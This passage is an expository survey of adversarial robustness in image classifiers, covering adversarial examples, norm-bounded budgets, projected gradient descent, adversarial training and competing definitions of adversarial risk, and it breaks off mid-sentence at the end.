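# Defining adversarial robustness and comparing defences on a common benchmark

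## Adversarial examples, attacks and defences

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are functions that take an image and return one label from a fixed list. The image is represented as a list of numbers, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with one number per pixel for a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for a colour image. A neural-network classifier uses these numbers to compute a probability for each label and returns the label with the highest probability.

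Training adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of numbers, to make a quantity called the loss small. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 90% means a loss of about 0.1, and 1% means a loss of about 4.6. An attacker can use the same methods to increase the loss by holding the parameters fixed and changing the image.

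### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly, picked a wrong label for each, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. The exact minimum is very hard to find, so they approximated it with a numerical optimiser. They succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one set of photographs, the altered versions look the same to a person as the originals, but the network labelled them all "ostrich". They called the altered images adversarial examples.

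Random noise reduces a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial changes of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to handwritten digits with a standard deviation equal to the whole range from black to white. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% right. Changes designed for the network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 of that range, reduced its accuracy to zero. Some of these images also fooled networks that had not been used to make them. When the researchers enlarged the changes to 0.1, a second network trained on entirely different images had an error rate of 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of that size.

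Security researchers had encountered the problem before. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a spam email could get past a linear filter with a few changes that left it readable.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave much like linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every number by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the effects add up, and with n inputs and an average weight size of m, the total shifts by εmn. For an image with 150,000 numbers, weights of size 0.01 and changes of 0.03, the total shifts by 45. If the signs were random, the effects would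 mostly cancel and the typical shift would be about 0.12. A fast attack that the paper built on this idea worked well, which supports the explanation but does not prove it.

The term's meaning has since broadened. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no consistent definition in the literature and defined an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Such an input need not resemble a correctly classified image, though most of the experiments concern small changes to a given image.

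### MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers run many of these experiments on three public collections of labelled images.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (2012 challenge set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Handwritten digits | Animals and vehicles | Photographs of many kinds of object |
| Image size in pixels | 28 × 28, grey | 32 × 32, colour | Varies, 472 × 405 on average, colour |
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 after cropping to 224 × 224 |
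| Classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images | 60,000 | 50,000 | 1,281,167 |
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000, plus 50,000 for validation |

MNIST is the easiest of these datasets. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, recommends it to people who want to try methods on real data with minimal preparation, and the digits are already centred and scaled to one size. The classes of CIFAR-10 do not overlap. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, lists them as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

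*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full ImageNet dataset held 14,197,122 images by August 2014. In robustness papers, "ImageNet" normally means the much smaller challenge set, in which each photograph has one correct label out of 1,000. The counts in the table come from ImageNet's download page, and the average size comes from *Understanding the impact of image and input resolution on deep digital pathology* (2022). Networks of this kind need inputs of one fixed size, so in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton shrank every photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and fed the network patches of 224 × 224.

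### Norm balls and budgets

"A small change" needs a formula. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe three distances in wide use:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance: square each pixel's change, add the squares and take the root.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel.

Take a grey image of four pixels with the values (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8), and alter it in two ways.

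| Altered image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8) | 1 | √(0.4²) = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7) | 4 | √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first alteration is smaller under L0, but the second is smaller under L2 and L∞. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances matches human perception perfectly.

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of a given input. Its radius, written ε, is the perturbation budget, the most an attacker may change the input. With an L∞ budget of 0.1, each pixel may change independently by up to 0.1, so the first pixel of the example may lie anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3 and the second anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The second altered image is therefore inside the L∞ ball of radius 0.1, but it is outside the L2 ball of the same radius because its L2 distance is 0.2. This is why a budget must be reported with the distance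 it uses.

The most common budget for colour images is 8/255 in L∞. Image files commonly store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 rescales it to run from 0 to 1. This budget lets the attacker raise or lower every stored value by up to 8, or about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Some papers write the same budget as ε = 8. An undefended network can fail on much smaller changes. Carlini and Wagner made one misclassify ImageNet photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

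MNIST budgets are much larger, typically 0.3, which is more than 76 steps. Goodfellow and colleagues justify large budgets on MNIST by pointing out that each pixel roughly records ink or no ink, so people can still read the digit after a big change in grey level.

### Projected gradient descent

The attacker's problem is now a piece of optimisation. Given an image x with correct label y, a network with parameters θ and a loss L, find the change δ that solves

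maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

with every pixel still between 0 and 1. Trying all the candidates is hopeless. At 8/255 each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which allows roughly 10^3,780 images.

Attackers instead use the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel's value rises. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. Because the gradient is only reliable close to where it is computed, one large step can miss nearby points with higher loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the following version.

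1. Pick a random starting point inside the norm ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Project: if a pixel has strayed more than ε from its original value, or out of the range from 0 to 1, reset it to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times, and if computing time permits, start again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

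As a formula, with Π for the projection, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))].

On the four-pixel image, let ε be 0.1, α be 0.04 and the current point be (0.29, 0.41, 0.48, 0.82). If the gradient's signs are (+, −, −, +), the step gives (0.33, 0.37, 0.44, 0.86). The first two pixels are now more than 0.1 from their original values of 0.2 and 0.5, so the projection resets them to 0.30 and 0.40.

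PGD may stop at a local peak of the loss and miss a higher one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of images. The peaks were far apart but nearly equal in height, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they could not rule out isolated higher peaks. PGD can therefore prove that an adversarial example exists, but not that there is none.

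### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the network on adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on images altered by their one-step attack. On MNIST, this cut the network's error rate under the same attack from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a single objective:

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

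The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the network has to do well on the worst image in each ball. If the inner loss were small for every image, no allowed change could fool the network. In practice, training can only approximate this min-max problem. For each batch, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, replaces the images with the altered ones, and updates the parameters to lower the loss on those. By Danskin's theorem, such updates reduce the worst-case loss if the loss function is smooth and the maxima are exact. Neural networks meet neither condition, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

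With seven PGD steps per image, the method takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each step adds a gradient computation to every update. It also needs a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up giving every image the same label. The one-step attack takes less computation, but it cannot replace PGD at large perturbation budgets because the network learns to resist only that attack and still fails against PGD.

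With a budget of 0.3, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues classified 98.8% of clean test images correctly and 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training, so training for robustness had reduced clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 score also depended heavily on the attack. The network scored 56.1% against the one-step method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

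Other defences change the architecture, penalise large gradients or add a detector for suspicious inputs. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* that no single mechanism deals with every threat. Several well-known defences have failed against stronger attacks, including defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner defeated.

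### What the attacker knows and wants

A threat model describes the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the norm ball covers only the capabilities.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters and the defence in full, and so can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, sometimes for a limited number of queries. Biggio and Roli add a middle case, in which the attacker knows the type of model but not its parameters, and trains a substitute on similar data. Attacks computed on a substitute often work on the real target, as the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues had suggested, but they are weaker than direct attacks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy under a direct attack using seven steps of PGD, and 64.2% when the changes were computed on an independently trained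 copy. Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access throughout, on the grounds that hiding the parameters gives little protection if the attacker can use a substitute.

An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the model gives it any label other than "cat", while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives it a particular wrong label, such as "dog". PGD needs only a small change for targeted attacks, which is to compute the loss for "dog" and move the pixels to lower it. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a model can resist most targeted attacks and still be very vulnerable to untargeted ones.

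### Two unsettled questions

The robustness objective of Mądry and colleagues treats the original label as correct everywhere in the norm ball around an image. They note that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle. Nobody could tell what the original image showed, but the objective would still count a wrong guess as the model's error. This problem is harder to notice when the attacker can make only smaller changes, and researchers disagree about which label an altered image should have. They also disagree about whether a norm ball contains the changes that matter.

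Defences are hard to compare fairly when they use different network sizes and training data. *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard, lists one method twice for CIFAR-10, at 65.87% accuracy under attack with a large network and 62.76% with a smaller one, both with extra training data. A competing method reaches 60.73% with the smaller network and no extra data. These figures alone don't show which method is better, even if the attack used to measure them was strong enough to find most of the adversarial examples.

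## Which label the model's answer is compared with

Suppose someone alters a picture of a 3 and a model labels the result "8". Whether this is an error can depend on whether we compare the "8" with the model's own answer before the change, the true label of the original picture, or the true label of the altered picture. Researchers have used all three, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) finds no universally agreed definition. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, warns that mixing up the definitions can lead to claims that seem contradictory but are not.

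### Three definitions

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions by this comparison. In their notation h is the model and c is the true rule, which gives every possible input its correct label. The attacker receives a randomly drawn input x and may replace it with any x′ in the ball of radius r around it. The three risks are:

- prediction-change risk = Pr[some x′ in the ball has h(x′) ≠ h(x)]
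- corrupted-instance risk = Pr[some x′ in the ball has h(x′) ≠ c(x)]
- error-region risk = Pr[some x′ in the ball has h(x′) ≠ c(x′)]

The error region is the set of all inputs that the model gets wrong, and error-region risk is the chance that a random input lies within distance r of this region. The ball of radius r around an input x includes x itself, so if the model already gets x wrong, x counts towards both corrupted-instance and error-region risk even without an attack.

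*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2021) calls error-region risk "exact-in-the-ball", because the model has to match the true rule exactly throughout the ball. It calls corrupted-instance risk "constant-in-the-ball", because the model has to give the same answer everywhere in the ball.

Szegedy and colleagues defined robustness by whether the model's prediction changes. The training objective of Mądry and colleagues instead compares the model's answer with the original image's label, as corrupted-instance risk does. Benchmarks report robust accuracy, which is one minus corrupted-instance risk. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still defines robust accuracy this way, as the share of test images for which no allowed change makes the model give an answer other than the original label.

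Two assumptions make the three risks equal. If no allowed change alters the true label, then c(x′) = c(x), and error-region risk equals corrupted-instance risk. If the model also classifies every original input correctly, then h(x) = c(x), and prediction-change risk equals the other two. Diochnos and colleagues accept both assumptions for images that look alike to people, if the model gets the originals right, but neither assumption holds in general.

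Suggala, Prasad and colleagues proposed a stricter hybrid definition in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018). They count a change as adversarial only if the model was right about x, the true label stays the same, and the model is wrong about x′. The true label comes from a reference classifier, which for images is human vision. Under this definition, a mistake the model makes without any attack is an ordinary error, and a change that turns a 3 into a real 8 does not count as adversarial.

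### A three-bit example

Suppose an input is three bits, x1, x2 and x3, and all eight possible inputs are equally likely. The true rule c is "x1 and x2 and x3", which gives label 1 to 111 and label 0 to every other input. The attacker may flip one bit. The two classifiers to compare are a perfect copy of c and one that always answers 0.

The perfect copy changes its answer whenever a flip leads into or out of 111. Any flip of 111 does this, as does one particular flip of each of 110, 101 and 011. The remaining four inputs are at least two flips away from 111, so the attacker cannot change the copy's answer on them. Half of the inputs are therefore vulnerable, and prediction-change risk is 1/2. Corrupted-instance risk is also 1/2, because the copy's original answer is always the true label. Error-region risk is 0, because the copy is correct on every input.

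The constant classifier never changes its answer, so its prediction-change risk is 0. Its answer differs from the original label only when the original input is 111, which gives a corrupted-instance risk of 1/8. It is wrong only at 111, which is at most one flip away from four of the eight inputs (111 itself and its three neighbours), so its error-region risk is 1/2.

| | Copy of the true rule | Always 0 |
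|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error rate | 0 | 1/8 |
| Prediction-change risk | 1/2 | 0 |
| Corrupted-instance risk | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Error-region risk | 0 | 1/2 |

The true rule is the better classifier under error-region risk, but the constant classifier, which ignores its input, is better under corrupted-instance or prediction-change risk. The hybrid risk of Suggala and colleagues is 0 for both, because the constant classifier gets 111 wrong even without an attack, so that mistake does not count as adversarial. To find the best classifier, they use a weighted sum of adversarial risk and the ordinary error rate. With equal weights, the sum is 0 for the true rule and 1/8 for the constant classifier.

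The same is true of longer rules of this kind. For an "and" of k bits, Gourdeau and colleagues give the true rule's corrupted-instance risk as (k+1)/2^k. The constant classifier's risk is 1/2^k. With ten bits, the true rule's risk is about 1.1% and the constant classifier's is still lower, at about 0.1%.

Parity functions are the extreme case. A parity function outputs 1 if the number of ones among a chosen set of bits is odd, so flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label. The true rule therefore has the maximum corrupted-instance risk, 1, for any distribution of inputs. A classifier that always gives the same label has a risk of 1/2 on uniformly random bits. Error-region risk again reverses the order, with 0 for the true rule and 1 for the constant classifier.

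Corrupted-instance risk can also be too low, so neither it nor error-region risk is an upper bound for the other. If 011 is the only input that ever occurs under the three-bit rule, the constant classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of 0, because its answer always matches the label of 011. Its error-region risk is 1, because the attacker can flip the first bit to produce 111, which the classifier labels incorrectly.

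### Rules with up to 100 variables

Diochnos and colleagues studied how far the definitions diverge for monotone conjunctions, which are rules of the form "these bits are all 1". They measured robustness as the average number of bits an attacker has to flip in a uniformly random input. They proved the following, where |h| is the number of variables in the learned rule and |c| is the number in the true rule.

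| Definition | Average number of flips |
|---|---|
| Prediction change | exactly \|h\|/2 + 2^(−\|h\|) |
| Corrupted instance | between \|h\|/4 and \|h\| + 1/2 |
| Error region, if h = c | infinite |
| Error region, if h ≠ c | between min(\|h\|, \|c\|)/16 and min(\|h\|, \|c\|) + 1 |

The main term in the formula for prediction change comes from inputs where the answer is 0. To turn it to 1, the attacker has to set every variable in the learned rule to 1, and on average half of them are 0. The small extra term comes from the rare input on which they are all 1 already, where one flip changes the answer to 0. To cause an actual mistake, the attacker makes the shorter of the two rules true and the longer one false, which takes at most one more flip than the number of variables in the shorter rule. A learner can therefore raise its prediction-change robustness by adding irrelevant variables to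 its rule, but its error-region robustness cannot rise above the limit set by the true rule.

The experiment shows this happening to FIND-S, a standard learning algorithm that starts with a conjunction of all the variables, here 100, and deletes every variable that is 0 in some training example with label 1. For each of 30 sizes of the true rule, Diochnos and colleagues ran FIND-S 500 times, each time with a new random rule and new training data, and then attacked 10,000 fresh inputs. Once the true rule has 20 variables, only about one example in a million has label 1. The training set almost never contains such an example, so the learned rule keeps all 100 variables.

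Prediction-change and corrupted-instance robustness are then about 50 flips, whatever the true rule is. Error-region robustness is about half the length of the true rule, or roughly 10 flips for a rule with 20 variables, so the same classifier looks five times as robust under the first two definitions as under the third. FIND-S has in effect learned the constant classifier from the three-bit example. It almost always outputs 0, and it is almost perfectly accurate because the correct answer is 1 for only one in a million inputs.

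All three definitions concern whether a damaging input exists, even if an attacker might not be able to find it. For conjunctions, the search is easy. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018), the longer version of the paper, notes that an attacker can submit the all-ones input with a single bit set to 0, once for each bit, and learn exactly which variables the rule contains.

### How close the nearest mistake must be

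Error-region risk makes it possible to prove limits on robustness that hold for every classifier. Diochnos and colleagues studied inputs of n uniformly random bits, with any true rule and any classifier that is wrong on 1% of inputs. They proved that for large n, an attacker who may flip about 1.17√n bits can raise the error from 1% to 50%, and that about 2.34√n flips raise it to 99%. Their bounds for every n are a little weaker, at 1.52√n and 3.04√n.

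The reason is geometric. To resist attack, the mistakes should sit where as few other inputs as possible are near them. An isoperimetric inequality (a theorem about which sets have the smallest surroundings) shows that the best arrangement is a ball around a single string, for instance all strings with very few ones. The number of ones in a random string roughly follows a bell curve with mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2. The lowest 1% of that curve begins 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, which is about 1.16√n ones. A typical string is therefore about 1.16√n flips from a mistake even in this best case, and any other arrangement puts the mistakes closer. In general, raising the error from μ to μ′ takes about

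r ≈ √n · [Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)] / 2

flips, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

This number becomes a smaller share of the input as n grows. At 10,000 bits it is 117 flips, or 1.2% of the input, and at a million bits it is 1,170 flips, or 0.12%. Greater accuracy helps little. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from one input in a hundred to one in a million, only doubles the number of flips the attacker needs, to about 2.4√n. The bound applies unless the classifier makes no errors.

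Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had proved a related result for spheres. The model's task is to tell whether a point in n dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. If it misclassifies a fixed share of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most on the order of 1/√n. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, that distance is about 0.1.

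They also tested the theory on trained networks. One network, trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, made no errors on 20 million test points. PGD still found mistakes, on average only 0.18 away from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The attack kept every point on its own sphere, so the true label could not change and the choice between error-region and corrupted-instance risk made no difference. They then trained 60 more networks of three designs. Wherever they could measure an error rate, the distance to the nearest mistake was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate. Given unlimited data, a simple network suited to the task learned the boundary perfectly and had no adversarial examples.

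The bounds explain much less for real images, which do not fill a cube or a sphere evenly. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the images, with an average L2 distance of 6.59 from an image to the nearest error. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. A far more robust classifier with about the same accuracy is therefore geometrically possible.

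Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this kind of check into a general method for estimating the geometric limit from samples. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, improved the estimates. On CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255, they found that the geometry allows an imperfect classifier to be more than 93% robust, compared with about 82% in the earlier estimate. The trained networks mentioned so far scored between 46% and 66% at that budget. The estimate shows only that a suitable set of mistakes exists, and nobody knows how to train a classifier that makes only such mistakes. Even so, it is good evidence that high-dimensional geometry is not the main reason image classifiers fail. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that the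 sphere result probably does not explain adversarial examples in practice by itself.

### The case for each definition

Diochnos and colleagues recommend error-region risk as the default. Under this definition, a classifier that matches the true rule has zero risk, as it should, and every successful attack makes the classifier mislabel the altered input. Measuring this risk requires the true label of every altered input, but a test set supplies labels only for the originals. Researchers have asked people to relabel altered images, but nobody can do this for all the inputs in a norm ball.

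A classifier with low error-region risk can also be impossible to learn. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that, for any non-trivial class of rules, no algorithm can guarantee low error-region risk on every distribution of inputs, even if the attacker may flip only one bit. For example, suppose that the first two bits are equal in every input that occurs, and that the true rule copies one of them. No amount of data can show which bit it copies. When the attacker flips one of the two bits, the two possible rules disagree, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong under one of them. If the inputs are uniformly random bits, however, a learner can find robust conjunctions from a number of examples polynomial in n, provided that the attacker's budget grows no faster than log n.

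Most experiments use corrupted-instance risk, which needs only the model and an ordinary labelled test set, and which applies even when labels are noisy and no exact true rule exists. Its weakness is that it assumes nearby inputs share a label. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that if the balls around the data points overlap and form one connected region, zero risk is possible only if the true rule gives the same label everywhere. Corrupted-instance risk therefore suits problems whose classes lie well apart, while error-region risk is more suitable when many inputs lie near a boundary.

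Prediction-change risk needs no labels. *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness* (2020) adopts this as a principle and treats robustness and accuracy as separate properties that should be measured separately. This position is coherent, but it makes prediction-change risk of little use alone, since any constant classifier gets a perfect score.

Liu relates the quantities in a formula. For two classes and one fixed way of changing the inputs, it amounts to

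Ã = A·A* + (1 − A)(1 − A*),

where A is ordinary accuracy, A* is the chance that the model's answer stays the same, and Ã is the chance that its answer on the changed input matches the original label. The model ends up with the original label either because it was right and stayed with its answer, or because it was wrong and switched. With A = 95% and A* = 90%, Ã is 86%. The formula is exact only if errors and changes of answer are independent, and a real attacker would choose changes that break this. Still, it makes clear that corrupted-instance risk mixes accuracy with stability.

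Liu calls the corrupted-instance and prediction-change definitions more natural and includes error-region risk only for completeness, while Diochnos and colleagues have the opposite preference. Much of this disagreement is about what the label describes. A spam email is still spam after the sender has padded it with harmless words, because the label describes what the sender is doing. The filter's answer should therefore be compared with the original label. In chess, the label "White is winning" describes the position on the board, so after someone moves a piece, the program's answer should be compared with the correct label for the new position. Photographs usually resemble the spam case when the changes are tiny and the chess case when they are large.

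*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) offers a compromise in which the size of the ball varies with x. The model has to give a constant answer around x only as far out as the best possible classifier does. In the three-bit example, this leaves no ball around 111 or its three neighbours, so the true rule has a risk of 0 and the constant classifier has a risk of 1/8, from its mistake on 111.

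### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Networks trained to resist attacks usually lose some accuracy on unaltered images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that this loss may be unavoidable, and proves that it is unavoidable in an artificial problem.

In their problem, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature of the input equals y with probability p, say 95%, and −y otherwise. The other d features are each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is tiny. Each of these weak features alone predicts y only slightly better than chance, but their average can predict it well. With η = 3/√d, the expected value of the average is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches y more than 99% of the time.

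Suppose the attacker can change every feature by up to 2η. With 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, so each feature can change by up to 0.06. That is far too little to flip the sign of the first feature, which is +1 or −1. But it is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, which reduces the accuracy of the classifier that relies on their average to less than 1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

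No classifier can combine the advantages of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, robust accuracy is at most δ·p/(1 − p). With p = 95% this is 19δ, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. After the attack, the weak features of an input with label +1 look exactly like those of a clean input with label −1. If the first feature is +1, the whole input looks like a clean −1 input whose first feature is wrong. Such clean inputs make up 5% of the −1 class, and a classifier with 99% accuracy must predict −1 on most of them, so it also predicts −1 on most of the attacked inputs. More data would not help, since the classifier with the lowest possible error rate has the same weakness.

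This theorem is about corrupted-instance risk, and its proof depends on that definition. In the proof, the most probable label for the attacked input is −1. If c always gives the most probable label, the attacker has almost always changed the true label, and a classifier that always agrees with c has an error-region risk of 0. Suggala and colleagues proved the general version for their hybrid definition. They showed that if the reference classifier is as accurate as possible, so is every classifier that minimises a weighted sum of ordinary and adversarial risk.

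The redefinition is a convincing answer to Tsipras and colleagues only in applications where the label describes the altered input itself. In their problem, as with the spam email, y is fixed before the attacker changes the input, so the attacker destroys evidence about y without changing y. A definition that counts the wrong answer as correct doesn't help someone who needs to know y, and the loss of accuracy still matters to that person.

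The dispute disappears under what Suggala and colleagues call a margin condition, which holds if the most accurate rule never changes its answer within distance ε of any input that occurs. They showed that the usual definition then produces no conflict either. In their test case the inputs fill two squares separated by a gap of width 2, and 30% of the labels in each square are wrong, so no classifier can have an error rate below 30%. Training for robustness kept the error at 30% for ε up to 1, half the width of the gap. With larger ε the error could rise if the training gave enough weight to robustness.

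In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the classes in real image datasets are separated by a margin, and proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when this is so. They attribute the observed loss of accuracy to training methods, which either fail to produce functions that change slowly enough around each image or generalise badly to new images. This is the strongest argument against an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness on the standard benchmarks, because it accepts the usual definition of robustness and uses real data.

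When classes overlap, accuracy and robustness can conflict under corrupted-instance risk, depending on details such as how common each class is. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022) worked out the best robust classifiers for classes with bell-shaped distributions. With two equally common classes, the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. If one class is more common than the other, no classifier is best at both. They also give an example with three classes in a row, where the middle class makes up 30% of the data and the outer ones 35% each. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower corrupted-instance risk than the most accurate classifier, as the constant did in the three-bit example.

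Requiring the model to withstand every change in the ball also matters. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), if a model may fail on a small fixed share of the changes, the gap between its robust performance and the best clean performance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows. This result is reassuring about random disturbances, but an attacker will look for the changes on which the relaxed standard lets the model fail.

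Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the problem to the training objective, which compares probabilities, not just labels. Suppose that the true probability of "cat" is 90% for an image x and 60% for a slightly blurred version x′. The usual robust objective compares the model's output at x′ with the 90% for x. A model that outputs the true probabilities everywhere then incurs an avoidable loss, so training pushes it towards answers that are too uniform across nearby images. Pang and colleagues instead compare the output at x′ with the true 60%, and call this measure the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. It applies the error-region comparison to probabilities, and a model minimises it by outputting the true probabilities.

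They also derived how the two objectives are related. If one measures differences between probabilities with a proper distance, then

|R − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ R + C,

where R is the usual robust error and C is the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within each ball. Lowering R at first also lowers the upper limit on SCORE. Once R falls below C, however, the lower limit C − R starts to rise, so further training against the usual objective has to make the model worse by the other standard. In a one-dimensional example of theirs, SCORE began to rise when R reached about 0.12, which was the value of C.

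Nobody knows the true probabilities at x′ for real images, so Pang and colleagues could not train on SCORE directly. Instead, they replaced the usual loss with a squared error based on the theory. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, this raised a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 81.5% to 83.8% on clean images and from 49.1% to 49.6% under attack. The gains are modest, and the new loss function may help for reasons unrelated to the definition of robustness.

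The reply by Pang and colleagues is also narrower than its title suggests. When they score their models, they assume that the most probable label is the same throughout the ball, which makes their measure identical to ordinary robust accuracy. In the problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the most probable label changes within the ball, so the two measures differ and the theorem about robust accuracy still stands. Pang and colleagues accept that robustness and accuracy still conflict in practice even under their own definition, which they attribute to a shortage of training data.

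## Which changes to an input should count

All the risks defined so far depend on a set of allowed changes, which in most experiments is a norm ball. Ideally, this set would contain exactly the changes that preserve the correct label. Norm balls leave out some of these changes and include some that alter the label.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

Suppose a row of pixels crosses a pen stroke and has the values (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0). Moving the picture one pixel to the right turns the row into (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0). People would still read the same digit, but one pixel has changed from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The L∞ distance is therefore 1, the largest possible, while the usual MNIST budget is 0.3. If the stroke runs through 20 rows, 40 pixels change and the L2 distance is √40, or about 6.3, while some MNIST experiments use an L2 budget of 2.

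Rotating and shifting an image can make a classifier fail. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their size in each direction. The attack has only three parameters, one angle and two shifts, so they could try a grid of 775 combinations on each image. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet. Robustness to L∞ changes did not make classifiers robust to rotations and shifts, and combining the two kinds of attack reduced accuracy more than either alone.

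### Changes of meaning inside the ball

An invariance-based example is an input altered so that its true label changes while the model's answer stays the same. Corrupted-instance risk counts that answer as correct because it matches the original label, but error-region risk counts it as a mistake.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give a simple case. A classifier that first rounds every MNIST pixel to black or white resists most L∞ attacks, since few pixels are close enough to the threshold to cross it. But a 1 and an altered version that people read as a 4 can become identical after rounding, so the classifier must give both the same label.

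Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched systematically for such examples inside a norm ball around the original image. Without this limit the attack would be trivial, because any digit that the model mistakes for an 8 would count as an altered version of every 8.

Their method uses no information about the model:

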